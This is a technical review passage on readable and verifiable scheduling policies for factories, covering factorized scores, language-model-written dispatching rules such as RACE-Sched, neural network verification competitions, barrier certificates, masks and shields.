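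The assumption of gradual change is also doubtful for scheduling, where a small difference in processing time can change which machine is the bottleneck. More fundamentally, two shops can have the same five concept values and need different decisions, because five ratios can't represent everything in the state that Xiao and colleagues found sufficient.

The "best possible policy" in the bound therefore takes only the five concepts as inputs and chooses only among the five rules. The theorem doesn't limit how far that policy's schedules are from the optimum, and it doesn't guarantee that ProRL's search will find the best program of a given depth.

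### The Factorized Scheduling Principle

The Factorized Scheduling Principle (FSP) gives each waiting item a score made of parts that people can plot. The version of *Factorized Scheduling Principle* from September 2026 defines the score as

S(x) = Σ φₖ(xₖ) + Σ ψₖₗ(xₖ, xₗ)

Here *x* lists the item's features, each scaled to between 0 and 1. Each φ is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the score, and each ψ is a surface showing the additional effect of two features together. The policy selects the item with the highest score. With four features, a reader has four curves and at most six surfaces to examine, but with 20 features there could be 190 surfaces.

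Without further conditions, the same score function could have several explanations. For example, the developers could plot an effect of x₁ − 0.5 as a curve for feature 1. They could also leave that curve flat and put x₁ − 0.5 into the surface for features 1 and 2, which would wrongly suggest that feature 2 was involved. Centring constraints prevent this by requiring every curve to average zero and every surface to average zero along each row and column. The misleading surface breaks the second requirement because its average for a fixed x₁ is x₁ − 0.5 rather than zero. The developers prove that, under these constraints, only one set of curves and surfaces fits a given score function. The proof doesn't imply that a second training run would produce the same function.

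Training adjusts the curves and surfaces with two signals. One makes a choice more probable in proportion to the reward that immediately followed. The other uses the average score of the waiting items as a forecast of future reward and corrects it after each step. Using the same function to set priorities and forecast reward avoids the need for a second function, but it is somewhat awkward because a queue full of urgent items should have high scores but a low forecast of future reward.

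FSP scores each item using only that item's features. A change in job C therefore can't reverse the order of jobs A and B unless it also changes one of their features. Scoring items separately makes the policy easier to read and lets it run with any number of items, but excludes some good policies. The developers acknowledge that an exact score of this kind may not exist when items strongly affect one another.

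### FSP's tests at other sizes

The developers trained FSP with 10 items and tested it with 5, 10, 15 and 20, without retraining. None of the three main tasks is a job shop, and none includes anything equivalent to a job that has to visit several machines in order. In wireless scheduling, the policy decides which user may transmit. In inventory replenishment, it decides which product gets a full delivery while the others get half. In warehouse clearance, it decides which product to sell off before the stock overflows.

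The table gives the average reward on 100 new systems of each size, and higher is better. The Whittle index, an older priority method, was also fitted only at 10 items. The last column shows the best of six methods that the developers trained separately for each size.

| Task | Items | FSP | Whittle index | Best separately trained method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless | 5 | 0.085 | 0.096 | 0.131 |
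| Wireless | 10 | 0.103 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Wireless | 15 | −0.285 | −0.337 | −0.251 |
| Wireless | 20 | −0.781 | −0.888 | −0.752 |
| Inventory | 5 | −0.206 | −0.231 | −0.127 |
| Inventory | 10 | −0.412 | −0.405 | −0.429 |
| Inventory | 15 | −0.712 | −0.723 | −0.643 |
| Inventory | 20 | −0.726 | −0.921 | −0.742 |
| Warehouse | 5 | 0.630 | 0.596 | −0.610 |
| Warehouse | 10 | 0.738 | 0.677 | 0.696 |
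| Warehouse | 15 | 0.712 | 0.621 | 0.637 |
| Warehouse | 20 | 0.649 | 0.605 | 0.545 |

FSP performed best at every size in warehouse clearance. In small wireless systems, it did worse than the Whittle index and most of the separately trained methods. The inventory results are mixed, and FSP's apparent win at 20 items is uncertain. The best competitor there, a deep Q-network (DQN), scores −0.742 in the main results but −0.722 in a more detailed appendix table, and the second figure would put the DQN slightly ahead of FSP.

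The new systems also contained items with different characteristics from those in training, and this difference made many of the networks perform worse. With 10 warehouse items, DQN's score fell from 0.883 on the training system to −35.2 on the new ones, while FSP's fell only from 0.823 to 0.738.

FSP may have avoided a collapse because it applies the same function to every item, rather than because it is readable. Learning to Dispatch does the same with its scoring network. DQN receives the features of all the items as one long list, so it can learn rules that depend on an item's position in the list. The Whittle index also scores items individually, and it too avoided a collapse. To separate the two explanations, the developers would need to test an ordinary neural network that scores one item at a time.

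The plots show that in warehouse clearance, a high profit margin raises an item's priority at moderate stock levels but not when there is little stock to sell. Each task also included a feature of pure random noise. Its curve was nearly flat in the wireless and warehouse tasks, as it should be. For inventory, the developers say only that the curve has no clear upward or downward trend. A noise feature with such a curve could still affect decisions, and an engineer who saw one in a factory policy would have a specific fault to investigate.

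### What readability costs in performance

To measure how much performance is lost by making a policy readable, researchers would have to compare a readable policy with a network that has the same inputs, actions and training data, and also measure how well people understand each. None of these studies does all of this, but some come close to a fair comparison of performance.

ProRL's readable program outperformed its neural competitor, which had the same inputs and actions. A large enough network could closely imitate any ProRL program, so the gap arose because training failed to find a good network, not because programs are inherently better at choosing rules. A factory has to use the policies that training actually produces, and in this comparison choosing a readable policy did not reduce performance.

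Restricting the policy to a menu of rules may hurt performance more. On a standard 6 × 6 instance, ProRL, the neural selector and the best single rule all had a gap of 7.27%, and 10,000 training schedules did not reduce it. The limit of five rules or five concepts probably kept the policies from finding a better schedule. A network by Corsini and colleagues, which picks operations directly, had a smaller gap than ProRL at six of Taillard's eight sizes when it sampled 512 schedules per instance. At 15 × 15, its gap was 6.5% against ProRL's 9.14%, even though ProRL had trained on the test instance. At 100 × 20, ProRL had the smaller gap, 1.02% against 2.1%.

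This drawback comes from restricting the actions, so it also applies to neural networks that select rules. Xu and colleagues suggest evolving the candidate rules by genetic programming instead of writing them by hand. That could improve the schedules, but planners would then have to understand the evolved formulas as well as the program that selects them.

FSP can be compared with DQNs running on the systems they were trained on. In warehouse clearance, FSP's reward was 5% to 9% lower than DQN's at all four sizes. In inventory replenishment, the two were close, with FSP ahead at three sizes. In wireless scheduling, DQN did better at 5 and 10 items, and FSP did better at 15 and 20. FSP was trained only at 10 items, so transfer may explain some of its shortfall at other sizes.

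In these tests, the loss in scheduling performance from using a readable policy ranged from none to moderate, depending on the task and on what the readable form left out. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that readable policies schedule worse.

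## Scheduling rules written and revised by language models

Genetic programming changes formulas at random and uses a simulator to eliminate the bad ones. A language model can make more targeted changes because it can draw on its training text about due dates, bottlenecks and scheduling code. Researchers therefore use language models to write dispatching rules as short programs.

### The design loop

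The model writes a priority function, which gives each waiting operation a score. In the two-job shop, with *p* again standing for the next operation's processing time and *r* for the job's remaining hours, the first attempt might be:

```
def score(p, r):
    return p
```

If the job with the lowest score goes first, this is the shortest-processing-time rule. The simulator returns a makespan of 11 hours. The next prompt contains the code, the result and a request for a better function. The model might then return `p - r`, which gives job A a score of 3 − 9 = −6 and job B a score of 2 − 3 = −1. Job A now goes first, and the makespan falls to 10 hours. The better functions go into the prompts for the next round. The finished function runs as ordinary code, so choosing a job doesn't require a language model.

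*EvoDR* (Qiu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) applies this loop to a factory that makes parts, assembles them into products and ships an order only when all its products are ready. One language model writes the rules as code, and a second reviews the code and suggests improvements. The first model is prompted to combine two rules, write a completely different one, follow the reviewer's suggestions or adjust the constants. The loop selects rules based only on their tardiness in simulation.

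A full design run with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, cost about $0.19, and the finished rule took less than a millisecond per decision. Claude's rules led to about 7% less tardiness than GPT-4o-mini's, but Claude cost 64 times as much, and only 75% of its code worked, compared with 96% of GPT-4o-mini's.

Qiu and colleagues then compared design methods on 20 instances based on data from a Chinese appliance manufacturer. Each method could test up to 200 rules on ten of the instances, and the final test used the other ten. The table gives average tardiness.

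| Method | Instances used for design | Unseen instances |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest due date first | 8,909 | 5,005 |
| Genetic programming | 7,938 | 4,521 |
| Repeated prompting, no evolution | 7,868 | 4,151 |
| FunSearch, an earlier language-model method | 7,938 | 4,079 |
| EvoDR | 7,503 | 4,073 |

On the unseen instances, EvoDR's rules produced 10% less tardiness than those from genetic programming, but only 2% less than those from prompting the model repeatedly. Most of the gain over genetic programming there therefore came from using a language model rather than from EvoDR's search method. The limit of 200 rules also put genetic programming at a disadvantage, since it can generate formulas with almost no computation and often tests thousands.

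The reviewer's suggestions reduced tardiness only slightly more than random ones did. In a separate test, average tardiness was 1,273 without suggestions, 1,107 with suggestions picked at random from a list, and 1,084 with the reviewer's own. Qiu and colleagues conclude that suggestions may help mainly by keeping the model from settling on one kind of rule too early.

They also tested EvoDR under 24 operating conditions, where its average tardiness was 17% lower than that of the best hand-made rule. However, they designed a new rule for each condition, so the test doesn't show that any single rule works well under all of them.

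### A library of 400 rules

A rule that suits a busy shop may do badly after a breakdown, so for *DSevolve*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a library of 400 rules. They started it with seven scheduling philosophies, such as relieving bottlenecks or looking ahead. They then sorted the rules by how evenly each one loaded the machines, how long it kept jobs waiting and how much it differed from the others. In each category they kept the rule with the shortest average makespan, even if rules in other categories had shorter ones.

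When an order arrives or a machine breaks down, a selector picks one rule, which stays in use until the next such event. The selector is itself a neural network that takes 22 numbers describing the shop and returns a score for each rule. To train it to rank the rules, Zhou and colleagues simulated all 400 to the end of the schedule from many different states.

They write that this approach keeps dispatching rules interpretable but, as with the rule-selecting network of Lassoued and colleagues, a planner still can't tell why the network chose a rule. This network makes fewer choices, about eight per test instance, but each is among 400 rules that few people would have read.

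The selector improved performance modestly. On medium-sized test instances, the average makespan was 5,297, compared with 5,397 with the best single rule from the library used throughout. Zhou and colleagues also tried having the network select 20 rules, simulating each from the current state and using the one with the shortest makespan. This reduced the average to 5,043, a larger improvement than the network achieved alone.

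The simulations also give a planner a reason that anyone can check: the chosen rule had the shortest simulated makespan of the 20. A factory might not need the network. Twenty simulations took about 0.9 seconds on 20 parallel processors, so simulating the whole library would take around 18 seconds. That is too slow for choosing each job but might be acceptable after a breakdown.

### Language models that choose each job

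Researchers have also tried having a language model pick every operation directly. Cao and Yuan (2025), in *ReflecSched*, found that the models they tested made poor use of the information in their prompts. Removing the job and machine data, which made up over 70% of the prompt, hardly changed the makespan, even for a model with 685 billion parameters. When the prompt named the best dispatching rule for an instance, the model still did worse than the rule. The models chose, about 80% to 90% of the time, the operation that would finish soonest.

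Some mistakes would matter for safety. In one state, a small model's prompt included an instruction to put emergency jobs first and listed an emergency job among the available actions. The model's reasoning was confused or wrong in two of five attempts, and one answer included the false claim that the list contained no emergency job.

*DynaSchedBench* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) tested ten language models on 70 dynamic flexible job shops. Their average makespans were 1.0% to 1.9% above the best schedule found for each instance, compared with 1.1% for the best of 24 fixed rules and 51.5% for the worst. The language models avoided very bad schedules but did little or no better than a well-chosen rule, which needs almost no computation. All ten models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

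The study also reports an "observability paradox", in which more information makes the schedules worse, but the evidence for it is thin. The average gap was 0.65% with a short statistical summary of the shop and 1.66% with full structural information. The 1.66% average has a standard error of about 1.0, although 95% of the gaps were below 3%. A single schedule about 70% longer than the best would account for both the large standard error and the whole difference between the averages. The median gaps were much closer, at 0.25% and 0.35%.

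Giving the models a simulation tool tripled the amount of text they processed without improving the schedules. *Guiding Large Language Models with Genetic Programming-Evolved Heuristic Knowledge* (2026) instead supplies the model with knowledge extracted from evolved rules.

### How RACE-Sched works

RACE-Sched, by Cao and colleagues, revises rules while the shop is running by dividing the work between two streams. The fast stream applies the current rule, a Python function that scores every permitted pairing of an operation with a machine, and starts the highest-scoring pair. In their measurements, this took less than 0.1 milliseconds. The slow stream writes and tests new rules without making the fast stream wait, and took 77 to 114 seconds per update.

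The slow stream starts after a set number of decisions, or when performance drops by a set fraction from its recent best. It then works through these steps:

1. Summarise the recent states of the shop and retrieve stored rules that worked in similar shops.
2. Have the language model write a short strategy, such as giving priority to jobs that need the bottleneck machine.
3. Have it turn the strategy into a Python function.
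4. Compile the function with restricted access to other software, and discard it if this fails.
5. Compare it with the current rule in a simulator, called the sandbox.
6. Replace the current rule if the new one passes, or use the results to guide another attempt.

The replacement is atomic, which means that every decision uses either the old rule or the new one, never a mixture.

The stored rules contribute more than the repeated attempts. Across all benchmarks, the average gap was 9.4% for the full system, 10.3% with only one attempt per update and 14.1% without stored rules. If some of those rules came from the same benchmarks, part of this benefit would come from practice on the test problems.

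RACE-Sched compares shops only by their numbers of jobs and machines. It would therefore treat a metal shop and a chemical plant with 20 jobs and 5 machines each as identical, even though only the chemical plant has a tank that can overheat.

### Results and the claim about scale

The main benchmark, which Cao and Yuan created for ReflecSched, has 18 small instances with 3 to 5 jobs and 20 larger ones with 15 to 20 jobs. Instances in both groups have 3 to 5 machines, and jobs arrive, machines fail and orders are cancelled during the run. The table shows average gaps from the best known schedules. RACE-Sched and ReflecSched ran with several language models, named in brackets. In ReflecSched, the model writes advice for itself based on simulations and then picks each operation.

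| Method | Small instances | Larger instances |
|---|---|---|
| RACE-Sched (Qwen3-8B) | 9.54% | 5.33% |
| RACE-Sched (Qwen3-Coder-30B) | 4.97% | 8.89% |
| ReflecSched (Qwen3-8B) | 8.73% | 7.44% |
| ReflecSched (Qwen3-14B) | 6.71% | 7.67% |
| IDDQN, deep reinforcement learning | 13.58% | 9.82% |
| DAN, deep reinforcement learning | 13.47% | 10.40% |
| PPO-OC, deep reinforcement learning | 17.33% | 12.23% |
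| HMPSAC, deep reinforcement learning | 12.03% | 12.34% |
| Genetic programming | 39.20% | 72.41% |

On the larger instances, all six versions of RACE-Sched beat the best deep reinforcement learning method. The best version had a gap of 5.33%, against 9.82% for that method, so its schedules were about 4% shorter. But on the small instances, five of the six versions did worse than ReflecSched with Qwen3-14B, and on a simulated semiconductor tool the best version of ReflecSched was very slightly ahead.

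Cao and colleagues also write that neural schedulers "often exhibit poor generalization when transferring between different problem scales". They give no citation for this, and their table doesn't show it. From the small instances to the larger ones, three of the four neural methods improved and HMPSAC barely changed. The genetic programming rule, the only baseline that was a fixed formula, got much worse.

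But the table doesn't show good transfer by the neural methods either. Neither the RACE-Sched paper nor Cao and Yuan's, which describes the same baselines in more detail, gives the sizes of the shops used for training. The networks may have been trained on both sizes, in which case there was no transfer to measure. The larger instances also have more jobs per machine, which tends to reduce every method's gap. RACE-Sched's improvement isn't evidence of transfer, because the system can write new rules for each shop.

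The 72.41% for genetic programming is suspiciously high. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, which used different instances, every evolved formula stayed within 20% of the best method on average. Xu and colleagues also found that genetic programming usually beat reinforcement learning on flexible job shops. The formula in the RACE-Sched comparison was probably poorly trained or badly adapted to the benchmark. Cao and Yuan also chose the instances so that no simple rule would have a large overall advantage, which favours methods that adapt.

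The comparison also lacks ordinary dispatching rules. In the ReflecSched study, the best of 24 rules for each instance did about as well as ReflecSched. A planner couldn't know in advance which rule that would be, but including dispatching rules in the comparison would have shown how much of RACE-Sched's advantage requires a language model.

The benchmarks ran the two streams one after the other. The reported gaps may therefore leave out any performance lost by following an outdated rule for a minute or two while the model writes a new one.

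### What the sandbox can establish

Cao and colleagues say that testing in the sandbox ensures safety. The sandbox runs the old and new rules on *n* simulated cases each and calculates three numbers:

improvement = (M_old − M_new) / M_old

effect size = (M_old − M_new) / s

t = (M_old − M_new) / √(s_old²/n + s_new²/n)

M is a rule's average result, such as its average makespan. The standard deviations s_old and s_new measure how much each rule's results vary, and s combines the two. All three numbers must reach set thresholds, but the paper doesn't say what the thresholds are.

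Suppose the old rule averages 100 hours, the new one averages 97, and both have a standard deviation of 6 hours. The improvement is 3% and the effect size is 0.5. With 20 cases per rule, t is 1.58, just below the usual one-sided 5% threshold of about 1.7. With 50 cases per rule, t is 2.5 and the new rule passes. Both rules run on the same number of cases (n), so t always equals the effect size times √(n/2). For a fixed number of cases, the last two tests therefore amount to one test with the stricter threshold.

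Repeated testing weakens this evidence. If a rule no better than the current one has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such rules will pass in independent tests. The system could then keep changing rules without improving the schedule.

More seriously, the tests measure scheduling performance, not harm. In the chemical plant, a new rule could shorten the makespan by leaving a reactive batch in the warm tank longer, and it would pass unless the engineers had made the waiting limit a condition in the simulator. Even then, 20 cases without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rule breaks the limit in fewer than about 14% of similar cases.

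The sandbox therefore provides statistical evidence about the cases it replays, not proof that a rule is safe. It can still keep rules that crash or schedule badly from reaching the plant. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have to build scenarios that reflect the plant's main disturbances, and that the system may need several update cycles to respond to a new kind of disturbance. Each cycle takes about 100 seconds, so the plant could run for several minutes under a rule that doesn't suit the situation.

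### Readable rules that change in operation

Each version of a RACE-Sched rule is a fixed, deterministic program that a trained person may well be able to read. But the system as a whole is not fixed or deterministic in the same sense, because an update can change the action it takes in the same shop state. The draft annex for medicines allows only frozen models in critical applications, so a learned policy that replaces itself during production would probably not qualify, however readable each version is. RACE-Sched also runs a language model during production, whereas EvoDR needs one only at the design stage.

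Reading every version could also become impractical. At 100 seconds per update, an eight-hour shift allows 288 updates. If one in ten produced a new rule, someone would have to review about 29 rules per shift. RACE-Sched records a short explanation of why each candidate passed or failed, but it doesn't wait for a person to approve the change. An accident investigator would also need a record of which version was active at each decision.

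Switching rules can cause problems that a test of either rule alone would miss. Suppose the old rule postpones long jobs until the end of the shift, and the new one postpones jobs that need a certain machine. A long job that needs that machine could be postponed by one rule and then the other, and wait longer than it would under either alone. To catch this, the sandbox would have to start from the current state of the shop, including how long each job has already waited.

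A factory could test each new rule offline and have an engineer approve it, as with a network retrained outside production, but this would give up some of the speed that makes RACE-Sched attractive. In one simulated machine failure, RACE-Sched wrote a new rule and finished with a makespan of 29.6, compared with 35.0 for a version that kept a single rule. A factory that wants this speed could approve a small library of rules in advance and use a readable program to switch between them, or it could let the rules change freely within limits that a separate, fixed program enforces.

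## Formal verification and safety layers

Engineers can limit what a policy does without being able to interpret it. Formal verification proves, before the policy runs, that the policy satisfies a specified property in every state in a given set. A safety layer is a separate component that blocks, corrects or replaces unsafe actions while the policy runs.

### Verifiable policies

A class of policies is verifiable for a given property if available tools can prove that property of its members in the time the factory can wait. Readability helps, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The small trees that Bastani and colleagues extracted from networks are verifiable for some properties, and so are many small networks. A readable Python function from RACE-Sched may not be, because it can contain arbitrary loops, and no algorithm can answer every question about every such function.

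ProRL's programs are among the easiest policies to verify. Each condition compares a weighted sum with zero, so the states that lead to a particular dispatching rule satisfy a short list of linear inequalities. If the property being verified is also linear, a standard solver can quickly check whether any of those states violates it. A program at ProRL's maximum depth of 4 has at most 16 endpoints, so 16 checks cover the whole program.

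### A proof by hand

The ProRL program printed earlier selects the most-work-remaining rule if

1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST > 0

All five concepts lie between 0 and 1. LD and AO have positive weights, so they lower the sum most when they are 0. AM has a negative weight, so it lowers the sum most when it is 1. Whatever their values, these three concepts and the constant together contribute at least 1.00 − 0.84 = 0.16. The program must therefore choose most work remaining whenever

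0.84 JD + 1.84 ST < 0.16

For example, if JD and ST are both 0.05, the left side is 0.134, and the program chooses most work remaining for every combination of the other concepts, which no number of tests could cover.

However, the proof applies to few states. Even when JD is zero, ST must be below 0.087, so the longest unscheduled operation must be less than 10% longer than the shortest. In most shops, that would be rare until late in the schedule.

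Tighter limits on the inputs allow stronger proofs. In a 15 × 15 shop, for instance, if AO is a share of all operations, it stays at or below 1/15, and the program never chooses most work remaining when ST is 1 and JD is at least 0.04. This guarantee would not hold if AO could reach 1.

These results prove which rule the program chooses, not that the plant is safe. Suppose a reactive batch in the warm tank has only one short operation left. The most-work-remaining rule ranks it last, so in the states that the first proof covers, the program makes this batch wait while jobs with more work go ahead, even though the proof is correct.

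For the appendix on "policy verification" in *Scheduling That Speaks*, ProRL's developers sampled 20,000 state-action pairs and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that draws similar points close together. The three rules form visible clusters. Such a plot may help a reader see how the program divides up the states, but it covers only the samples, and the appendix contains no proof.

### Interval bounds through a small network

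Verifying a network starts with the same idea of finding the smallest and largest possible values. Suppose a tiny policy decides whether to process a batch next. Its inputs are *w*, the share of the permitted wait that the batch has used, and *d*, the length of its next operation on a scale from 0 to 1. The network has two hidden units:

a = max(0, 2w + d − 1)

b = max(0, w + d − 1)

score = a − b

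The function max(0, ·), called ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The policy processes the batch next if the score is above zero. Engineers want to prove that it always does so once the batch has used at least 80% of its permitted wait, meaning for *w* between 0.8 and 1 and any *d* from 0 to 1.

Interval arithmetic carries these ranges through the network. The expression inside *a* lies between 0.6 and 2, so *a* does too. The expression inside *b* lies between −0.2 and 1, so *b* lies between 0 and 1. The score then lies between 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 and 2 − 0 = 2, so the calculation does not rule out a negative score.

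The range is too wide because it combines the smallest *a*, which requires *d* = 0, with the largest *b*, which requires *d* = 1. An exact search avoids this by splitting the problem at the uncertain unit. If *b* is zero, the score equals *a*, which is at least 0.6. If *b* is positive, the score is (2w + d − 1) − (w + d − 1) = w, which is at least 0.8. The score is positive in both cases, so the property holds.

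Each uncertain unit can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce about a billion. Practical tools therefore calculate bounds first and split only where necessary. The best ones also carry linear formulas through the network instead of plain numbers, so that an input such as *d* can partly cancel out. Most tools also search for a counterexample, an input that violates the property, while they attempt the proof.

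### How large a network the tools can handle

Verification tools compete every year on a common set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools on networks that range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

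Verifying small networks with few inputs is now fairly routine. One older benchmark consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. When researchers first verified these networks, checking a single property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 of the benchmark's problems with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

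Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The network with 138 million parameters classifies images, and some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. Most of the image problems concern small changes to one picture, whereas assessors of a factory policy would often want a property to hold in every permitted state, which is a much larger set. The competition's benchmark of safety certificates for control systems does cover whole state spaces, but its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

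On the hardest set in the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 problems. That set contains image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. Such training can reduce performance. When the property allowed larger changes to each pixel, about 1.3% of problems timed out after 1,000 seconds, but the networks classified only 57% of ordinary images correctly. When it allowed smaller changes, accuracy was about 84%, and 7% to 14% of problems timed out.

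Verifiers can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, returned 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN returned one. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months, mostly with an AI coding agent. Rounding causes further problems because many tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the network that runs in the factory rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that other software can check, which would help a factory that has to defend its evidence to an assessor.

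### A verified scheduler for computer clusters

Scheduling networks are harder to verify than one would expect from their parameter counts, because a graph network applies the same weights to every operation and repeats this over several rounds. In a 20 × 20 shop, Learning to Dispatch calculates about 102,000 hidden values (400 operations × 2 rounds × 128 units) before it scores any job.

Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, verified a similar network, Decima, which schedules work on computer clusters rather than in a factory. Decima scores every stage of work that is ready to start and picks the one with the highest score. Written out as an ordinary network, it has 140 layers, with a median of 5,845 hidden units for 5 jobs and 10,997 for 10 jobs.

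They checked strategy-proofness, which means that users can't get their jobs scheduled earlier by misstating what the jobs need. Factories have the same problem, since a department could move its order forward under the most-work-remaining rule by overstating the hours. In the tests, the owner of a waiting job could overstate its duration and number of tasks by up to 20 times, and the tool had to prove that no such claim would get the job scheduled next.

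Ordinary bounds became too loose over so many layers. Wu and colleagues therefore also worked backwards, assuming the property had failed and calculating what values the hidden units would then need to have. In their small example, a failure would require one unit to be −1.5 or lower, but the permitted inputs only allow values from −0.1 to 1. This contradiction proves the property without splitting. With this method, the tool settled 49 of 66 five-job problems within an hour each, compared with 26 for forward bounds followed by an exact solver.

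Most of the properties held, but at least 20 failed, so Decima is not always strategy-proof. (The published totals of 257 proved, 20 disproved and 28 unknown add up to 305, although there were 298 problems.) Wu and colleagues chose states in which the two leading jobs had similar scores, so the failures don't show how often users could manipulate the scheduler in practice. Each proof also starts from one particular set of jobs, so a factory would need a new proof whenever its orders changed, or a more general property that takes longer to check.

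The tool also checks sequences of decisions. With 20 candidate jobs, five decisions allow up to 3.2 million sequences. To save time, the tool recalculates only the jobs that changed, which works because Decima treats each job as a separate graph. The saving would probably be smaller for a job shop, where every decision links jobs that share a machine.

### Proofs about a plant over time

A batch's waiting time depends on many decisions and on what the plant does between them. Proving that a batch will not wait too long therefore requires a model of the plant as well as the policy.

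Probabilistic model checking calculates the exact probability of an event in a given model. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) combines a trained policy with a Markov decision process of its environment and passes the result to Storm, a model checker. An engineer could use this method to calculate the probability that any batch exceeds its permitted wait during a shift. The method also works for policies that sample their actions, but the draft annex for medicines excludes such policies from critical applications.

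Formal verification is difficult here because there are so many states. In a shop with 20 jobs and 20 machines, each job can have completed between 0 and 20 operations, which gives about 3 × 10²⁶ combinations before time is included. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) reduces this number by exploring only the states that the policy can reach. *COOL-MC* (2026) applies the same software to a policy for planning bridge maintenance, a task closer to production planning than sepsis treatment is.

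For a textbook job shop, this reduction is enormous. If all processing times are fixed and the policy always takes the top-scored action, it passes through exactly 401 states on a given set of orders. Engineers can then run it once and inspect the schedule, without any special tool. Verification becomes difficult again when processing times are uncertain, because if 40 operations can each finish on time or late, there are up to about a trillion combinations.

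### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A policy that sets valves produces no finished schedule to inspect, and the plant's temperatures and pressures vary continuously. Engineers can instead look for a certificate, a function of the plant's state that lets them prove a property of all future states at once.

Suppose a reactor should stay at 60 °C, and let *x* be the difference from that target. The reaction gives off more heat as it gets warmer, so without a correction the difference grows by 10% a minute. The policy can correct the temperature by an amount *u* of at most 2 °C a minute in either direction:

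next x = 1.1x − u

If *x* exceeds 20, the temperature keeps rising even at full cooling. At *x* = 21, for instance, the next value is 23.1 − 2 = 21.1. Suppose the policy sets the cooling *u* to 0.3*x*, up to the limit of 2, and the process always starts within 10 °C of the target.

A barrier certificate is a function B that meets three conditions:

- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
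- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- If B is zero or negative now, it is still zero or negative after the policy's next action.

Together, these conditions mean the plant can never reach an unsafe state. For the reactor, B = |x| − 15 works. It is negative at the start and positive when |x| exceeds 20 °C. The third condition is hardest to meet at *x* = 15, where full cooling brings the difference to 16.5 − 2 = 14.5. The reactor therefore always stays between 45 and 75 °C.

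A Lyapunov certificate proves that the plant also settles at its target. The certificate is a function V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else in a region, and smaller after every step. The plant must also be unable to leave that region. For the reactor, V = x² works, where x is the difference from the target temperature. Within about 6.7 °C of the target, the policy reduces this difference by 20% a minute. Between 6.7 and 15 °C, full cooling or heating reduces it by at least 0.5 °C a minute. A proof of this kind would have ruled out the endless motion that Cyranka and colleagues found in their pendulum formulas.

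Both proofs assume growth of 10% a minute. If deposits on the cooling surface raised this to 20%, the reactor could go from *x* = 15 to 18 − 2 = 16, and the barrier certificate would fail. The certificate holds for growth of up to about 13%. Engineers can build in such a margin, but they need plant measurements to know how large it should be.

If a neural policy sets *u*, the same conditions must be checked for every *x*, but without a simple formula. Researchers combine the policy, the plant model and the certificate into one network and pass it to a verifier. One benchmark in the 2026 competition does this for a simplified drone that moves in two dimensions. It has six inputs and 275 parameters, and its plant model is a small network trained to approximate the drone's motion, so the proof holds for that approximation. In the benchmark of safety certificates, the best tools settled all 12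 cases and found that six certificates held and six did not.

Industrial processes can be much larger. The policy for the metal plant's cooling system that Stobert and colleagues studied had 36 inputs, six times as many as the largest of these control problems. Certificates are therefore more practical for one reactor or control loop than for a whole plant.

### Masks

If a policy is too large to verify, engineers can restrict its actions instead. The simplest restriction is a mask, a list of the actions permitted in the current state. The program gives all other actions a probability of zero, whatever scores the network gives them. Many schedulers already work like this. Learning to Dispatch, for example, scores only the next operation of each job, so it can't start a job's third operation before its second. Engineers could add a rule that blocks a new batch when the warm tank is full.

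A mask that checks only the current state can still allow a deadlock. Suppose two machines have no storage space between them. Job A is on machine 1 and goes to machine 2 next, while job B is on machine 2 and goes to machine 1 next. The mask allowed each job to start because its machine was free, but now neither can move. To prevent this, the mask must also check whether an action could lead to a deadlock later. *Dynamic Scheduling for Flexible Manufacturing Systems Based on Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites several earlier methods for avoiding such deadlocks, many of them based on Petri nets.

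### Shields

A shield is a mask that software calculates from a model of the plant and a formal safety rule. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the idea in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They wrote the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the wait never exceeds two hours". A common way to calculate a shield works backwards from the danger:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule.
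2. Mark every state from which no action reliably avoids a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.
4. While the policy runs, block every action that could lead to a marked state.

Suppose a batch in the chemical plant can stay safely in the reactor but may spend at most two hours in the warm tank. The next vessel will be free in two hours, though a fault could delay it by another hour. If the policy releases the batch into the tank now and the fault occurs, the batch will wait there for three hours, and nothing the policy does later can prevent this. The shield therefore blocks the release until the vessel is due within one hour. A mask that checks only whether the tank is full would have allowed the immediate release.

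The shield can block the release but cannot prevent the fault. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) connects this distinction to the older supervisory control theory, in which a supervisor can disable only controllable actions and must still keep the system within its specification.

A shield doesn't depend on how the policy works, so engineers can retrain the network without recalculating the shield. The shield's model can also leave out most of the factory. A model of the tank might cover 100 temperature levels, waits of up to two hours, and up to four hours until the next vessel is free. If times are measured in whole minutes, that is about 3 million states, which is manageable and far fewer than the whole shop has.

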